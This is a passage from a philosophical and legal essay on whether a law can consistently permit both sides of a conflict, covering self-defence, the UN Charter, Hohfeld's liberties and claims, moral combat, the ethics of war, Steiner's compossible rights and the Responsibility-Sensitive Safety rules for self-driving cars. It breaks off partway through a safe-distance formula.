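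In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018), the computer scientist John Hooker proposes that it is unethical for machines or humans to choose a plan that they must rationally believe to be inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan. This principle also refers to itself. If it were the only test, it would again allow two consistent verdicts on a pair of incompatible plans, one in favour of each agent.

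Three mutually incompatible plans, however, produce no paradox under this principle. If A's plan is ethical, B's and C's are unethical because they conflict with it, and no ethical plan conflicts with A's. The same reasoning works starting from B's plan or C's, so there are three consistent ways to judge the plans. This case differs from attacks because incompatibility is always mutual, whereas A can attack B without B attacking A. Hooker has other tests, such as whether an agent's reasons would still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted on them, and these may rule out some of the plans.

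### Judging attacks in order

The lawgiver can break the circle by taking time into account:

An attack is wrongful exactly when, at the moment it begins, its target is not already committing a wrongful attack.

Every attack now has exactly one verdict. The first attack in a conflict is wrongful, since no earlier attack could justify it. The verdict on each later attack depends at most on the attacks before it. The proof works for any finite number of attacks.

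If A and B fight, whoever attacked first is the aggressor. In the ring of three, suppose A attacks B first. That attack is wrongful, so C may attack A. B's attack on C is wrongful whenever it comes, because C is either attacking no one yet or lawfully attacking A. B may defend himself against A, but that doesn't permit him to attack C.

In a long fight, the law has to treat each fresh blow as a new attack. Otherwise, if A attacked B and then surrendered, B could lawfully keep hitting him. Under this rule, B's next blow is wrongful because A is no longer attacking.

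Pre-emptive attacks are a problem for the exception for defence. Suppose B is about to shoot A, and A shoots first because nothing else would save him. A's attack is wrongful because B has not yet attacked, so B, who planned the murder, may lawfully fire back as the defender.

The lawgiver could say that B's attack begins when he raises the gun, which moves the starting point but still relies on the order of attacks. Alternatively, the law could permit force against anyone who is going to commit a wrongful attack. But then the verdict on A may depend on what B would do later, while the verdict on B depends on what A does now, so the verdicts are circular again. If each is about to strike and each knows it, either could again count as the aggressor under the law.

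The repair also handles simultaneous attacks. If A and B start attacking at the same moment, neither is responding to an earlier attack, so both attacks are wrongful. The rule allows no other verdict, and this one seems fair if each would have attacked anyway. But the lawgiver must not let agents claim defence against attacks that start at the same time as their own, because whether A's attack was wrongful would then depend on whether B's was, and vice versa.

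People may also disagree about when an attack begins. Suppose A launches a missile at 10:00 that lands at 10:30, and B fires a shell at 10:15 that lands at 10:16. A attacked first if attacks begin at launch, but B attacked first if they begin at impact. The law needs a single rule for when an attack begins, and someone who can apply it to the evidence.

### The UN Charter

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Article 51 makes an exception for defence. It provides that nothing in the Charter impairs states' right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to maintain peace. The two articles therefore don't contradict each other.

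The phrase "armed attack" does not distinguish lawful attacks from unlawful ones. If every armed attack gave its target a right of self-defence, an aggressor could claim that right as soon as its victim fought back. Lawyers reject this reading, and in 1949 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg endorsed the principle that there can be no self-defence against self-defence. So a state may defend itself only against an unlawful attack, and whether an attack is unlawful depends partly on whether it was itself self-defence. This test is not circular if the word "occurs" is read strictly, because a state may then respond only to an attack that has already begun.

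The right of collective self-defence lets a state defend another only if the victim declares that it is under attack and asks for help, as the International Court of Justice ruled in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). In the ring of three, each state claims to protect the state that is attacking it. C is unlikely to ask A for help while attacking A. Without such requests, all three attacks are unlawful, which is a consistent verdict.

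Requiring a request doesn't prevent larger rings. Suppose five states each attack the next: A attacks B, B attacks C, C attacks D, D attacks E and E attacks A. C could sincerely ask A for help against B, because C is attacking D and not A. Each of the other states could make a similar request. Because five is odd, the verdicts would still be contradictory if the law ignored the order of the attacks. The rule about timing is needed to remove the contradiction.

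States and lawyers disagree about how strict that rule is. Many accept self-defence against an imminent attack, citing a dispute older than the Charter. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later argued that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". There is much less support for using force against a more distant danger. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

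The exception is also narrower than the ban. In the Nicaragua case, the court treated only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks and mentioned a "mere frontier incident" as something less. A state that suffers a minor use of force is the victim of a breach of Article 2(4), but it may have no right under Article 51 to respond with force. This gap leaves some victims with only peaceful remedies, but it doesn't make the Charter inconsistent.

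### How much force a defender may use

If a law permitted any amount of force against an aggressor, a fruit seller could shoot a child for stealing an apple. Most legal systems therefore require force to be both necessary and proportionate. Force is necessary if nothing less harmful would stop the attack, and proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. If the seller can't run, shooting the child might be necessary, but it would not be proportionate.

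Article 51 of the UN Charter does not mention necessity or proportionality, but the International Court of Justice treats both as conditions of self-defence under customary international law. In 1988 a mine damaged an American warship in the Persian Gulf without killing anyone. The United States blamed Iran and destroyed two Iranian oil platforms as part of a larger naval operation. In 2003 the court ruled that the response was disproportionate.

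Under Hooker's strict standard of necessity, coercion must prevent nothing except the unethical act. A bystander may grab a mugger's arm, but no one may tie up a man to stop him from lying on his tax return, since that would also stop him from doing many harmless things. Machines may be easier to restrain precisely. If a household robot wrecks the furniture between cleaning jobs, its owner can install a fix that stops only the wrecking.

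Since this standard would rule out most arrests, Hooker allows more force if the wrongdoer has implicitly consented to it. A householder may tie up a burglar if she must rationally believe that he would tie her up in the same situation. The limits of defence then depend on the attacker's attitudes, so a burglar who would never restrain anyone gets more protection than a violent one.

If the law limits defensive force, both sides of a fight can be in the wrong. Suppose A slaps B and B responds by trying to stab him. A's slap was wrongful, but so is B's attack, because it is disproportionate. A may now defend himself against the knife, although he started the fight. The verdicts apply to acts rather than people, so A's slap can be wrongful and his later defence lawful without contradiction.

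Proportionality is harder to judge when there are many attackers. Suppose B can survive only by killing everyone who is trying to kill him. If the law weighs each attacker's death separately against B's, B may kill any number of them. If it adds the deaths together, a large enough gang can kill B and no one may use lethal force to stop it. Hereth argues that a view which permits unlimited killing is too extreme, and that only pacifism avoids the problem. But pacifism protects a single murderer from lethal force, just as adding up deaths protects a large gang. Someone who thinks B may kill one attacker, and perhaps three, has some reason to look for a limit short of pacifism.

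### Innocent attackers

Suppose someone secretly drugs A, who becomes delirious and tries to kill B. A intends to harm B, so this is an attack, but A is not to blame for it. If B can save himself only by killing A, whether he may do so depends on what makes an attack wrongful.

| What makes an attack wrongful? | May B kill A in self-defence? | May C use force against B to protect A? |
|---|---|---|
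| It violates the target's rights, whoever is to blame | yes | no |
| It violates the target's rights and the attacker is to blame | no | yes, if B knows that A is innocent |

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the first answer in "Self-Defense" (1991). She argued that B may kill A because A will otherwise violate B's right not to be killed, and that A can violate this right without being at fault. Michael Otsuka replied in "Killing the Innocent in Self-Defense" (1994) that A is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be. Since B may not kill an innocent bystander to save himself, Otsuka concluded that B may not kill A either.

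Both answers are consistent, but they protect different people. Under the first, A loses his life for something that was not his fault. The second requires B to accept death although he has done nothing, and it lets other people use force to stop him from saving himself. The second answer also makes the law harder to apply, because a victim can rarely tell whether an attacker has been drugged.

Kant's argument favours the first answer, since his theory of right concerns how people's outward acts affect one another and not their motives. But it covers only free acts, and a delirious man may not be acting freely. Kant distinguished attackers from bystanders. In his example, a shipwrecked man pushes another off a plank that can hold only one of them. The other man has attacked no one, so pushing him off is wrong. Kant thought courts should still not punish it, because the threat of execution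 can't deter someone who otherwise expects to drown at once.

Hooker's theory permits B to stop A's attack, but not always by killing A. The theory does not count behaviour as action if the agent can't explain it by coherent reasons, so stopping the attack does not violate A's autonomy. Killing A, however, also prevents everything A would have done after recovering, so B may kill A only if A would have done the same in B's place. If A is a committed pacifist, this condition fails, and B has to use milder means even if none is likely to work.

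A defence exception that covers only attacks does not apply to every innocent threat. In an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick, a man thrown down a well will crush the person at the bottom unless she destroys him with a ray gun. He does not intend to harm anyone, so he is not attacking her. If she fires, she attacks someone who is not an aggressor, which makes her the aggressor under the law.

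Thomson thought that the woman may fire her ray gun at the falling man. A lawgiver who agrees must extend the exception for defence to cover threats as well as attacks, but the woman then threatens the man as soon as she aims at him. If he also has a ray gun, and would survive the fall by landing on her, the lawgiver must either explain why he may not shoot first or permit both of them to shoot.

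## Can both sides of one fight be permitted to attack?

If the woman in the well may fire at the man falling towards her, and he may fire at her first, the law permits each to kill the other. A law is formally inconsistent only if it both permits and forbids the same act to the same agent, and these two shots are different acts by different agents. Whether a law can permit both shots depends on what each permission includes.

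### Two liberties or two claims

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld argued in 1913 that lawyers use the word "right" for several things, among them liberties and claims. If A has only a liberty to attack B, A has no duty to refrain from attacking, but B has no duty to let the attack succeed. If A also has a claim not to be obstructed, B has a duty not to obstruct the attack.

Suppose again that A and B choose at the same time whether to attack or hold, and that neither wins if both attack, so each attack obstructs the other. If both have only liberties, the law imposes no duty on either, so it can't contradict itself. Now suppose A also has a claim.

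1. B may attack A.
2. If A attacks, B must not obstruct A's attack.
3. An attack by B would obstruct A's attack.
4. So if A attacks, B must not attack.

When A attacks, the law both permits and forbids B's attack. A's claim alone causes this contradiction, and giving B the same claim adds a second contradiction.

| What A has | What B has | Formally consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty to attack | Liberty to attack | yes |
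| Liberty to attack and a claim not to be obstructed | Liberty to attack | no |
| Liberty to attack and a claim not to be obstructed | The same | no |
| Liberty to attack and a claim not to be obstructed | Duty not to attack | yes |

By contrast, both agents can have a claim not to be attacked, because each can respect the other's claim by holding, as it would under the plain ban.

Opposed liberties are common. Two boxers may each try to hit the other and block the other's punches. In *Moral Combat*, Moore and Hurd (2020) discuss examples from the law of war that Arthur Corbin, an early follower of Hohfeld, gave in 1919. A neutral shipowner may carry contraband to one side in a war, and the other side may seize it. A neutral ship may try to run a blockade, and the blockading navy may sink it.

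### Hobbes's right of nature

Other rules give most liberties some protection. Two people at a buffet may both reach for the last dessert, but neither may knock the other down to get it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called such general duties a "perimeter" around a liberty.

Thomas Hobbes described liberties that other people have no duty to respect. In *Leviathan* (1651), he defined the right of nature as each person's liberty to use their power to preserve their own life, by whatever means they judge best. Since almost anything might help someone survive, he concluded that without a government everyone has a right to everything, "even to one another's body".

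In Hobbes's state of nature, everyone has a right to everything, so both sides of any fight may attack. This is formally consistent because no one has a duty to leave anyone else alone. But Hobbes himself said that it protects no one, because nobody, however strong or clever, can be secure while everyone keeps this right. He therefore thought it rational for people to give up the right if others will do the same.

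Hobbes thought that some acts of violence are against reason. Someone who tortures a captive without believing it will help their own survival goes beyond the right of nature. But each person judges what their survival requires, so the captive can't rely on this limit.

One pair of opposed liberties remains even under the government Hobbes describes. He thought that the state may execute a man it has justly condemned, but that the man may still resist, because no one can give up the right to defend their own life.

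### Hurd's case against moral combat

Heidi Hurd thinks that when two people are in conflict, morality never puts both in the right. In the preface to *Moral Combat* (1999), she worries that morality might be "gladiatorial", so that one person can succeed morally only if another fails. She sets aside conflicts between one person's own duties, like those of Sartre's young man, who ought both to join the Free French and to stay home with his ailing mother.

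In her book, she rules this out with what she calls the correspondence thesis, that whether an act is justified determines whether others are justified in permitting or preventing it. She reasons that an act can't be both right and wrong, so if A is right to attack, B can't be right to stop the attack.

People who judge acts only by their consequences have a simple argument for this view. If an outcome is good whoever brings it about, one person can't be right to cause it while another is right to prevent it. The two parents who each ought to buy the last doll are no exception, since each would choose differently if they knew everything. But Moore and Hurd admit that people who think duties can differ from one agent to another can't use this argument. For these people, the main argument is fairness. Moore and Hurd imagine a malevolent god who gives no one person incompatible duties but gives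 people duties to thwart one another. Even if everyone then acted with good will and effort, some would have to fail.

In their formal argument, a permission is more than the absence of a duty. It is a "protected permission", which also puts a duty on others not to prevent the permitted act. Kant used the word "right" in a similar way, and so does Hillel Steiner, who holds that genuine rights can't conflict.

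1. Whatever is obligatory is permitted, so A may attack.
2. If A may attack, B must not prevent A's attack.
3. No one has both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it.
4. So B has no duty to prevent A's attack.

B has no permission to prevent it either, because step 2 forbids B to do so. The argument is valid, but step 2 restates the correspondence thesis. Anyone who thinks A's permission is only a liberty will reject that step.

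Moore and Hurd accept that unprotected liberties, which they call "naked liberties", exist. They agree, for example, that two people may each try to take the last dessert. But their formal system treats "A has no duty not to do this" as equivalent to "B has a duty not to prevent it". Neither person has a duty to leave the dessert alone, so each would have a duty not to take it first. To avoid this, they have to restrict the system to acts that morality regulates and treat the competition for the dessert as outside morality.

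That restriction is harder to accept when lives are at stake. Moore and Hurd argue that killing, unlike choosing a dessert, is not morally inert, and so they reject the view that soldiers simply have naked liberties in war. Yet they allow naked liberties in one of their own cases. Two mothers in the sea reach a plank at the same moment, and each puts her baby on it. The plank can hold only one baby and begins to sink. Moore and Hurd hold that at first neither mother may throw the other's baby off, but that these duties lapse once it is clear that neither will give way and both babies are about to drown. Each mother is then at liberty to throw off the other's baby and to resist the other's attempt to throw off hers.

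They say this is not moral combat because neither mother acts by right. But each may still do what the other may prevent. For a lawgiver, the case shows that opposed liberties can be an acceptable last resort, since a duty to hold back would mean that both babies die.

In most other cases, Hurd and Moore find that at most one side is in the right. Conscripted gladiators may not kill each other, though coercion may excuse them. The two disagree about innocent attackers. Hurd thinks the victim may not kill such an attacker, while Moore thinks the victim may and the attacker may not resist. Both deny that the woman in the well may destroy the falling man, and Moore adds that the man may kill her to stop her. If they are right, the law doesn't need to permit both shots. But anyone who agrees with Thomson that the woman may fire still has to decide whether the man may fire back.

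The thesis also seems to conflict with laws that forbid an act without letting others prevent it. In an example by the philosopher David Lyons, Alvin is about to make a speech that he has a duty not to make, but it would be wrong to stop him. Many legal systems treat defamation this way, making the speaker pay afterwards but rarely censoring the speech in advance. Moore and Hurd reply that duties are owed to particular people. Alvin may owe the person he defames a duty to keep quiet, while everyone else owes Alvin a duty not to silence him. This reply covers bystanders, but it fails if the victim must also let him speak. Moore and Hurd doubt that the victim has any such duty. A lawgiver could still impose one, because the speaker can obey a ban on defamation while the victim obeys a ban on silencing speakers.

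### Roles, cultures and incomparable values

Hurd (2020), in *Friendly Combat Over Moral Combat*, answers critics who offer three defences of moral combat. One is that people in different roles have different reasons for acting. Suppose the law permits defence only against an immediate danger, and a woman kills her violent husband in his sleep because she could never fight him off while he was awake. On this view, even if she was right to kill him, a judge with a special duty to apply the law might be right to convict her.

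Hurd thinks that if the killing was right, the judge ought to acquit. She argues that the rule of law bears on what the woman may do as well as on what the judge may do, so the woman was justified in breaking the law only if acquitting her would not damage the legal system too much. Hurd also rejects a compromise that lets judges look beyond the law whenever the purpose of their role requires it, because if other moral reasons always override the role, it gives judges no reasons of its own.

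Bustamante and Decat (2020), in *Incommensurability, Social Practices and Moral Dilemmas*, reply that this conception of morality is too impersonal. They think a moral theory must leave room for the relationships and projects that make up a person's life, and reject any morality that would not let a parent save her own child before a stranger. This is a good reason to accept that people can have different duties, but it doesn't follow that those duties include obstructing one another. For example, two parents may each swim to their own child first without either having a right to hold the other back.

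Relativism also allows for moral combat. If an act is right whenever the agent, or the agent's community, believes it is right, two people with different beliefs may both be right to thwart each other. Two of Hurd's critics, drawing on Wittgenstein, defend a subtler view on which shared practices, rather than mere beliefs, partly determine what people ought to do. On this view, two people from different societies could have duties that conflict when they meet.

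Hurd accepts that circumstances can change what is right. Helping a dying relative to die may be an act of care where there is no pain relief, but monstrous where good drugs are available. Once a society has settled on a rule of the road, its members ought to follow it. But she argues that in any one situation, two people can't both be right to thwart each other. Even if relativism is true, it offers little help to the author of a single law, because A and B have the same rules from the same authority even if they come from different cultures.

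Bustamante and Decat's main argument concerns values that can't be compared. They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz, who calls two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. For example, Mary devotes her life to science and wants to do research on human embryos, while Jane devotes hers to religion and believes such research must be stopped. If their ways of life are both valuable and can't be ranked, perhaps each is right to oppose the other.

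Hurd denies that values are incommensurable. She argues that people agonise over whether to become a nurse or a scholar because they think there are better and worse answers, and that no one settles such a question by tossing a coin. She adds that Mary and Jane are making claims about the good of patients and embryos, so their own choices can't settle who is right. Even if their values were incommensurable, Mary and Jane would have only naked liberties, and on Hurd's view their choice would be amoral.

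Bustamante and Decat are more convincing on that last point. A person who commits herself to a friendship or a career does so for reasons, even if she had equally intelligible reasons to choose something else. A liberty can therefore matter morally, but that doesn't make it a claim. The importance of Mary's research to her life doesn't by itself give Jane a duty to let it go ahead.

### Fletcher and Husak on justification

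Criminal lawyers have had a similar dispute about defences that justify an act rather than merely excuse it. George Fletcher, who wrote *Rethinking Criminal Law* (1978), argued that two opposed parties can't both be justified. On his view, if A is justified in using force against B, B may not resist and other people may help A, but if A has only an excuse, B may resist.

Douglas Husak challenged this view in "Conflicts of Justifications" (1999). The disagreement is largely about whether others may obstruct a justified act. If they may not, Fletcher is right, for the same reason that A's claim contradicts B's liberty. If a justified act is merely one that the criminal law does not forbid, both parties can be justified.

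The choice matters most when people make mistakes. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, hear a burglar on their dark staircase. The burglar leaves unnoticed, and A and B each go out with a gun. Each sees an armed figure and reasonably believes it is the burglar, about to shoot, but it is the other neighbour.

| What the law goes by | May A shoot? | May B shoot? |
|---|---|---|
| The facts | no, since B is not attacking | no, since A is not attacking |
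| The evidence each person has | yes | yes |

If permission depends on the facts, whichever neighbour starts to shoot first commits a wrongful attack, and the other may then fire in defence. The first shooter may have an excuse but is not justified. If permission depends on each neighbour's evidence, both may shoot from the start. This verdict is also consistent, because the two permissions depend on different people's information and neither neighbour has a right to succeed.

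Hurd's thesis is about which side is right given the facts. She calls it "patently false" as an account of when people are to blame, because two people with different information can each have good reason to think that they are permitted to thwart the other. So someone who believes that only one side can be right may still think that neither deserves punishment.

Courts have given different answers in similar cases. In *People v. Young* (1962), two New York detectives in plain clothes were arresting a youth. Young thought they were assaulting him and went to his aid, and one detective broke a kneecap in the struggle. New York's highest court upheld Young's conviction for assault, holding that anyone who defends a stranger does so at their own risk. The state later changed its law to protect people who make reasonable mistakes.

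In the English case *R v. Williams* (1983), a man named Mason saw a youth rob a woman, caught him and knocked him to the ground. Williams had not seen the robbery and thought Mason was beating the youth up. Mason falsely said he was a police officer but could produce no proof, and Williams punched him. The Court of Appeal quashed Williams's conviction because the jury should have judged him on the facts as he honestly believed them to be. An acquittal in such a case doesn't show whether the defender's act was permissible or only excusable.

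The evidence test has an awkward consequence when only one person is mistaken. Suppose B is about to shoot A because he reasonably mistakes him for a murderer, and A, who has done nothing wrong, understands the mistake. If the mistake makes B's attack lawful, and people may defend themselves only against unlawful attacks, A has to let B kill him. Fletcher avoids this by treating B's attack as excused but still unlawful. A lawgiver who wants to permit B's attack can instead let people defend themselves against any attack that is unjust on the facts, even if the attacker's evidence makes it lawful. Both A and B may then shoot, but neither has a duty to let the other do so.

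The facts test protects innocent victims better, but agents can only act on what they know. The evidence test gives them guidance they can follow, but it allows fights in which neither side breaks the law. An agent that does not attack complies with the law under either test.

### No self-defence against self-defence

The principle that there can be no self-defence against self-defence fits the facts test. A Nuremberg tribunal endorsed it in the Ministries case, the trial of Ernst von Weizsäcker, a former head official of the German Foreign Office, and other senior Nazi officials.

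Under the principle, at most one side of a fight has a right of self-defence, and sometimes neither does, as when both start attacking at the same moment. The principle also depends on not counting mistaken defence as self-defence. Otherwise, if B attacked A in the mistaken belief that A was attacking, A could not lawfully resist.

### The moral equality of combatants

Many people nevertheless think that soldiers on both sides of a war may kill each other, even if only one side has a just cause. The Open University's *The moral equality of combatants* (2016) defines this view as the claim that soldiers on both sides are equally permitted to kill and equally liable to be killed. "Liable" here means that killing them does not wrong them.

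The philosopher Michael Walzer defended the view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He separated the justice of going to war, which is mainly the responsibility of political leaders, from the justice of how the war is fought, which is the responsibility of soldiers. Walzer thought a soldier could fight an unjust war justly, and his example was the German general Erwin Rommel, who burned Hitler's order to kill captured commandos.

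One argument for equality is that each soldier threatens the other, so each may defend himself. But a bank robber and a guard may also threaten each other, and few people think this gives the robber a right to shoot. Another argument is that soldiers often can't tell whether their cause is just. This argument applies the evidence test, and it supports equal permission only if soldiers on both sides have good reason to believe their governments. By the facts test, ignorance can at most excuse an attack, not make it permissible.

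Jeff McMahan rejects the equality of combatants. In an interview for the Open University course, he compares Rommel to a burglar who has a rule against hurting pets or burning the house down. The rule makes him less bad than other burglars but doesn't make the burglary permissible. But McMahan doesn't call Rommel a murderer, because Rommel thought he was doing his duty under the accepted morality of war.

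McMahan (2021), in *The Battle of the Lexicons*, illustrates the objection with a man who is about to kill his uncle for an inheritance. A third person tries to protect the uncle, and the man kills them both. The defender did nothing to lose her right to life, so the man wronged her in much the same way as he wronged his uncle. McMahan thinks soldiers who only defend their compatriots against aggression are like this defender, so their enemies have almost no legitimate targets. He also finds it absurd that the same killing should be murder in a small conflict but permissible in one large enough to count as a war.

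On Arthur Ripstein's view, as McMahan reports it, the rules of war are prohibitions that apply to anyone who fights, and they give aggressors no moral permission to fight. Traffic rules similarly apply even to people who have no licence. An unlicensed driver acts wrongly by driving at all and commits a second wrong if he runs a red light. Likewise, a soldier in an aggressive war acts wrongly by fighting at all and commits a further wrong if he kills civilians.

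This interpretation makes the rules consistent, because a ban on killing civilians doesn't imply permission to kill soldiers. McMahan objects that it leaves out a wrong. An unlicensed driver who makes a perfect turn adds nothing to the offence of driving without a licence, but an aggressor who kills a defender wrongs another person. McMahan also argues that by not forbidding this killing, the law of war in effect gives aggressors a new legal permission.

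International law now expressly grants such a permission. Under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, members of a state's armed forces have a "right to participate directly in hostilities", whatever cause each side is fighting for. In practice, a captured soldier should not be tried merely for having fought. But the enemy has no duty to let him fight, so this "right" is a liberty, and soldiers on both sides can have it.

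Defenders of equal treatment reply that the law of war has a different purpose from morality, which is to limit suffering while both sides believe they are right and no court can stop the fighting. If soldiers on the unjust side were criminals from their first shot, they would have less reason to spare prisoners or to surrender. McMahan accepts much of this, and in "The Ethics of Killing in War" (2004) he argued that the laws of war should remain neutral between the two sides even though the morality of war is not. The law may then permit what morality forbids without contradicting itself, because the two sets of rules have different sources.

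International law reconciles the soldier's permission to fight with the ban on aggression partly by applying them to different agents. The UN Charter forbids states to start wars, and only people who can direct a state's policy can commit the crime of aggression, while the permission to fight belongs to soldiers. A law for A and B can't divide the rules this way, because A and B each decide for themselves whether to fight. If A starts the fight, the law can't both forbid A's attack as aggression and permit it as combat. But it can follow Ripstein's model and forbid A both to start the fight and to use poison in it. If A starts the fight anyway, the ban on poison still applies, but it doesn't permit A to attack.

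### Kant on law in war

A law that gave both sides of a war a right to win would contradict itself. Kant wrote in the *Doctrine of Right* that the law governing conduct during war is the hardest part of the law of nations, because it is hard even to conceive of law in a lawless condition "without falling into a contradiction". In war, no common judge can decide between the two states, and each uses force to pursue what it believes to be its right.

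Kant's solution was to give the law of war a narrower purpose, which is to keep it possible for warring states to stop fighting and live under common laws. A state therefore may not use its subjects as assassins or poisoners, or resort to other treacherous methods that would destroy the trust a lasting peace requires. It also may not wage war to punish another state, because only a superior can punish and states are equals. Both sides can obey these rules at once, whichever is in the right.

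Kant took a similar view of individuals without a government. If they intend to remain in that condition, he thought, they do one another no wrong by fighting, because whatever holds for one holds equally for the other. But they do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to stay where no one's rights are secure. Hobbes wanted people to leave this condition for their safety, whereas Kant thought they had a duty to leave it, because until a public authority settles what belongs to whom, each person may act on their own opinion of what is right.

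## Can boundaries or right-of-way rules keep agents' claims apart?

Once an authority has settled what belongs to whom, two people can want the same thing without both having a claim to it. Two drivers who reach a crossroads together both want to go first, but only one has the right of way, and no one has to decide whose journey matters more.

Hillel Steiner based a theory of justice on this idea in *An Essay on Rights* (1994). Schmidtz (1996) sets out the argument in a critical review, *Comments on Hillel Steiner's Essay on Rights*. Steiner thinks people need rights when they disagree about whose aims are better. They may then agree on who should have the freedom to act while still disapproving of each other's aims. Rights that let both sides go ahead would leave the dispute unsettled, so Steiner concludes that rights must be compossible, meaning that they can all be exercised together,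 and that if two supposed rights conflict, at least one of them is not a right.

### Rights to goals and rights to things

Steiner traces conflicts between rights to naked liberties, such as the liberty to use a public telephone that someone else may reach first. A naked liberty creates no conflict until someone has a duty that she can fulfil only by using it. Suppose two people have each promised to keep an appointment, and there is only one taxi in town. Each may take it, but whoever does makes the other break a promise.

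One person's duties can conflict for the same reason. In another of Steiner's examples, a florist has a duty to deliver flowers to a wedding and a duty to return his rented van, but he can't deliver the flowers without the van.

Steiner's remedy is to define each right by the physical acts it covers rather than by its goal. A nurse's duty to make a patient comfortable could require almost anything, so it might conflict with any other duty. A duty to help the patient sit up on request and to bring him a pillow is much less likely to cause conflict. Steiner calls rights "extensionally differentiable" if the acts they cover don't overlap in space, time and material. He claims that rights can all be exercised together if and only if they meet this condition.

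A short proof shows why it is sufficient. Let D(x) be a set of pairs, each containing a thing (which can be a place) and a time when agent x controls it.

1. For any two different agents a and b, D(a) and D(b) have no pair in common.
2. Each agent has a right to do only what uses pairs in its own set.
3. One agent's act can obstruct another's only if both need the same thing at the same time.

So no one's rightful act can obstruct anyone else's, even if the agents are enemies. The proof depends on a broad definition of what an act uses. If A burns rubbish on his own land and the smoke drifts into B's house, A must count as using B's air. Otherwise premise 3 is false.

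The sets D(x) are dated property rights, and Steiner accepts that all rights take this form. If the florist controls the van until noon and the rental firm controls it afterwards, the florist can give a customer a right to delivery at eleven but not at one. Steiner says all rights must be "funded", meaning that each duty has its own resources.

### Who gets what

Property rights settle which of the two poisoned agents may take the antidote, but the proof that both can exercise their rights at once holds whichever of them owns the antidote. It would hold even if one agent owned everything except the other's body. The proof therefore can't show that a division of property is fair.

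An extreme division can also make the law impossible to obey. In *Social Statics* (1851), Herbert Spencer pointed out that if landowners have a valid right to the whole surface of the earth, everyone else is a trespasser. For a person who owns no land, even the null action of standing still breaks the law.

Steiner avoids this result by giving everyone ownership of themselves and an equal share of natural resources. To defend equal shares, he imagines people meeting to divide a bundle of apples. Since no one has a better claim than anyone else, he thinks either everyone has a right to the whole bundle or everyone has a right to an equal share. Rights to the whole bundle would conflict, so he concludes that everyone has a right to an equal share.

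Schmidtz objects that there is a third possibility, in which the people at the meeting get equal shares and anyone who arrives later gets nothing. Steiner wants latecomers to have an equal share, so if two people have divided twelve acres and a third arrives, the newcomer should receive the value of four undeveloped acres. But a rule that excludes latecomers is just as consistent, and choosing between the two rules requires an argument about fairness.

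### Must rights never overlap?

*An Essay on Rights* has also drawn criticism for the claim that separation is necessary. *A Reformulation of the Structure of a Set Compossible Rights* (2019), published in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, argues that two acts can overlap without making each other impossible. For example, two people might both have a right to push the same broken-down car at the same moment, and neither would prevent the other from pushing. On this argument, Steiner's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

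A defender of Steiner could describe the acts more precisely, as two people pushing different parts of the bumper. But the law doesn't need to divide the bumper if the acts are compatible anyway. A lawgiver who accepts the criticism can allow shared paths and common land, provided that people can use them together, as well as private plots.

Schmidtz questions whether a law has to rule out every possible conflict in advance. Children learn "do not lie" as a simple rule and add exceptions when it clashes with something else they care about, such as not hurting innocent people for no reason. Courts refine rights in the same way, one case at a time. Steiner calls it a nightmare for a judge to have to specify people's rights after the event. Schmidtz replies that judges often can't avoid it, because no one can look up exactly which physical acts a right covers, and the parties are often in court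 because they disagree about that.

The reply is stronger for neighbours than for adversaries, because neighbours can wait for a judge to settle a question the law leaves open. Two armed rivals who each believe the law is on their side may fight before any judge hears the case.

### When someone's right stands in the way

Rivera López (1995) argues in *Steiner's Trilemma* that Steiner's theory has very implausible consequences because it does not treat rights as prima facie reasons, which stronger reasons can outweigh. He thinks the only plausible solution to some conflicts is to override someone's rights.

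In a well-known case from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to keep warm. Most people think he may do this, even though the cabin and furniture belong to someone else. If rights are reasons that can be outweighed, the owner keeps the right, the hiker's need outweighs it, and the hiker owes the owner compensation. This is consistent because the owner's right alone doesn't settle what the hiker may do. But someone has to weigh the need against the right, and adversaries will rarely agree on the result.

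Steiner argues that in any emergency, if people agree that a catastrophe will follow unless they give way, they have sufficient reason to waive their rights. If they refuse, the outcome is not a moral catastrophe by their own standards. Schmidtz responds that the people whose rights are in the way may know nothing about the danger, like the cabin's absent owner, and there may be no time to tell them.

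A lawgiver can also build an exception for emergencies into the right itself. *Equal Negative Liberty and Welfare Rights* describes a rule under which the first person to claim a piece of land owns it. Others may still use the land if they can't otherwise meet their basic needs without taking someone's resources, and if the owner keeps enough to meet his own. Under a similar rule for cabins, the hiker would violate no right. But if two hikers arrive and there is only enough firewood to save one, their claims to it conflict again, and the lawgiver would have to specify which hiker comes first.

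Steiner concedes that one kind of conflict remains even in his own theory. Suppose a police officer has a duty to stop each of two attacks but can reach only one. Steiner accepts that the officer fails in one of the two duties and asks whether any theory of justice can do better. The victims' rights are compatible, since the attackers could respect both, and the officer's duties conflict only because the attackers don't.

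### Right of way for driverless cars

On a road, fixed plots are of little use because everyone has to keep moving through the same space. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed a set of rules for this setting called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. RSS gives a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It formalises five pieces of common sense:

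- don't hit anyone from behind;
- don't cut in recklessly;
- let others give you the right of way, and don't take it;
- be careful where you can't see far;
- if you can avoid an accident without causing another, you must.

A car follows the first rule by keeping a safe distance from the car in front. The distance has to be long enough for the worst case the rules allow, in which the front car suddenly brakes hard and the rear car speeds up briefly before its driver or software reacts. The minimum is

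d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + ρa)² / 2b − v_f² / 2c,

or zero if this figure is negative. The symbols have the following meanings:

- vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- ρ is the rear car's response time;
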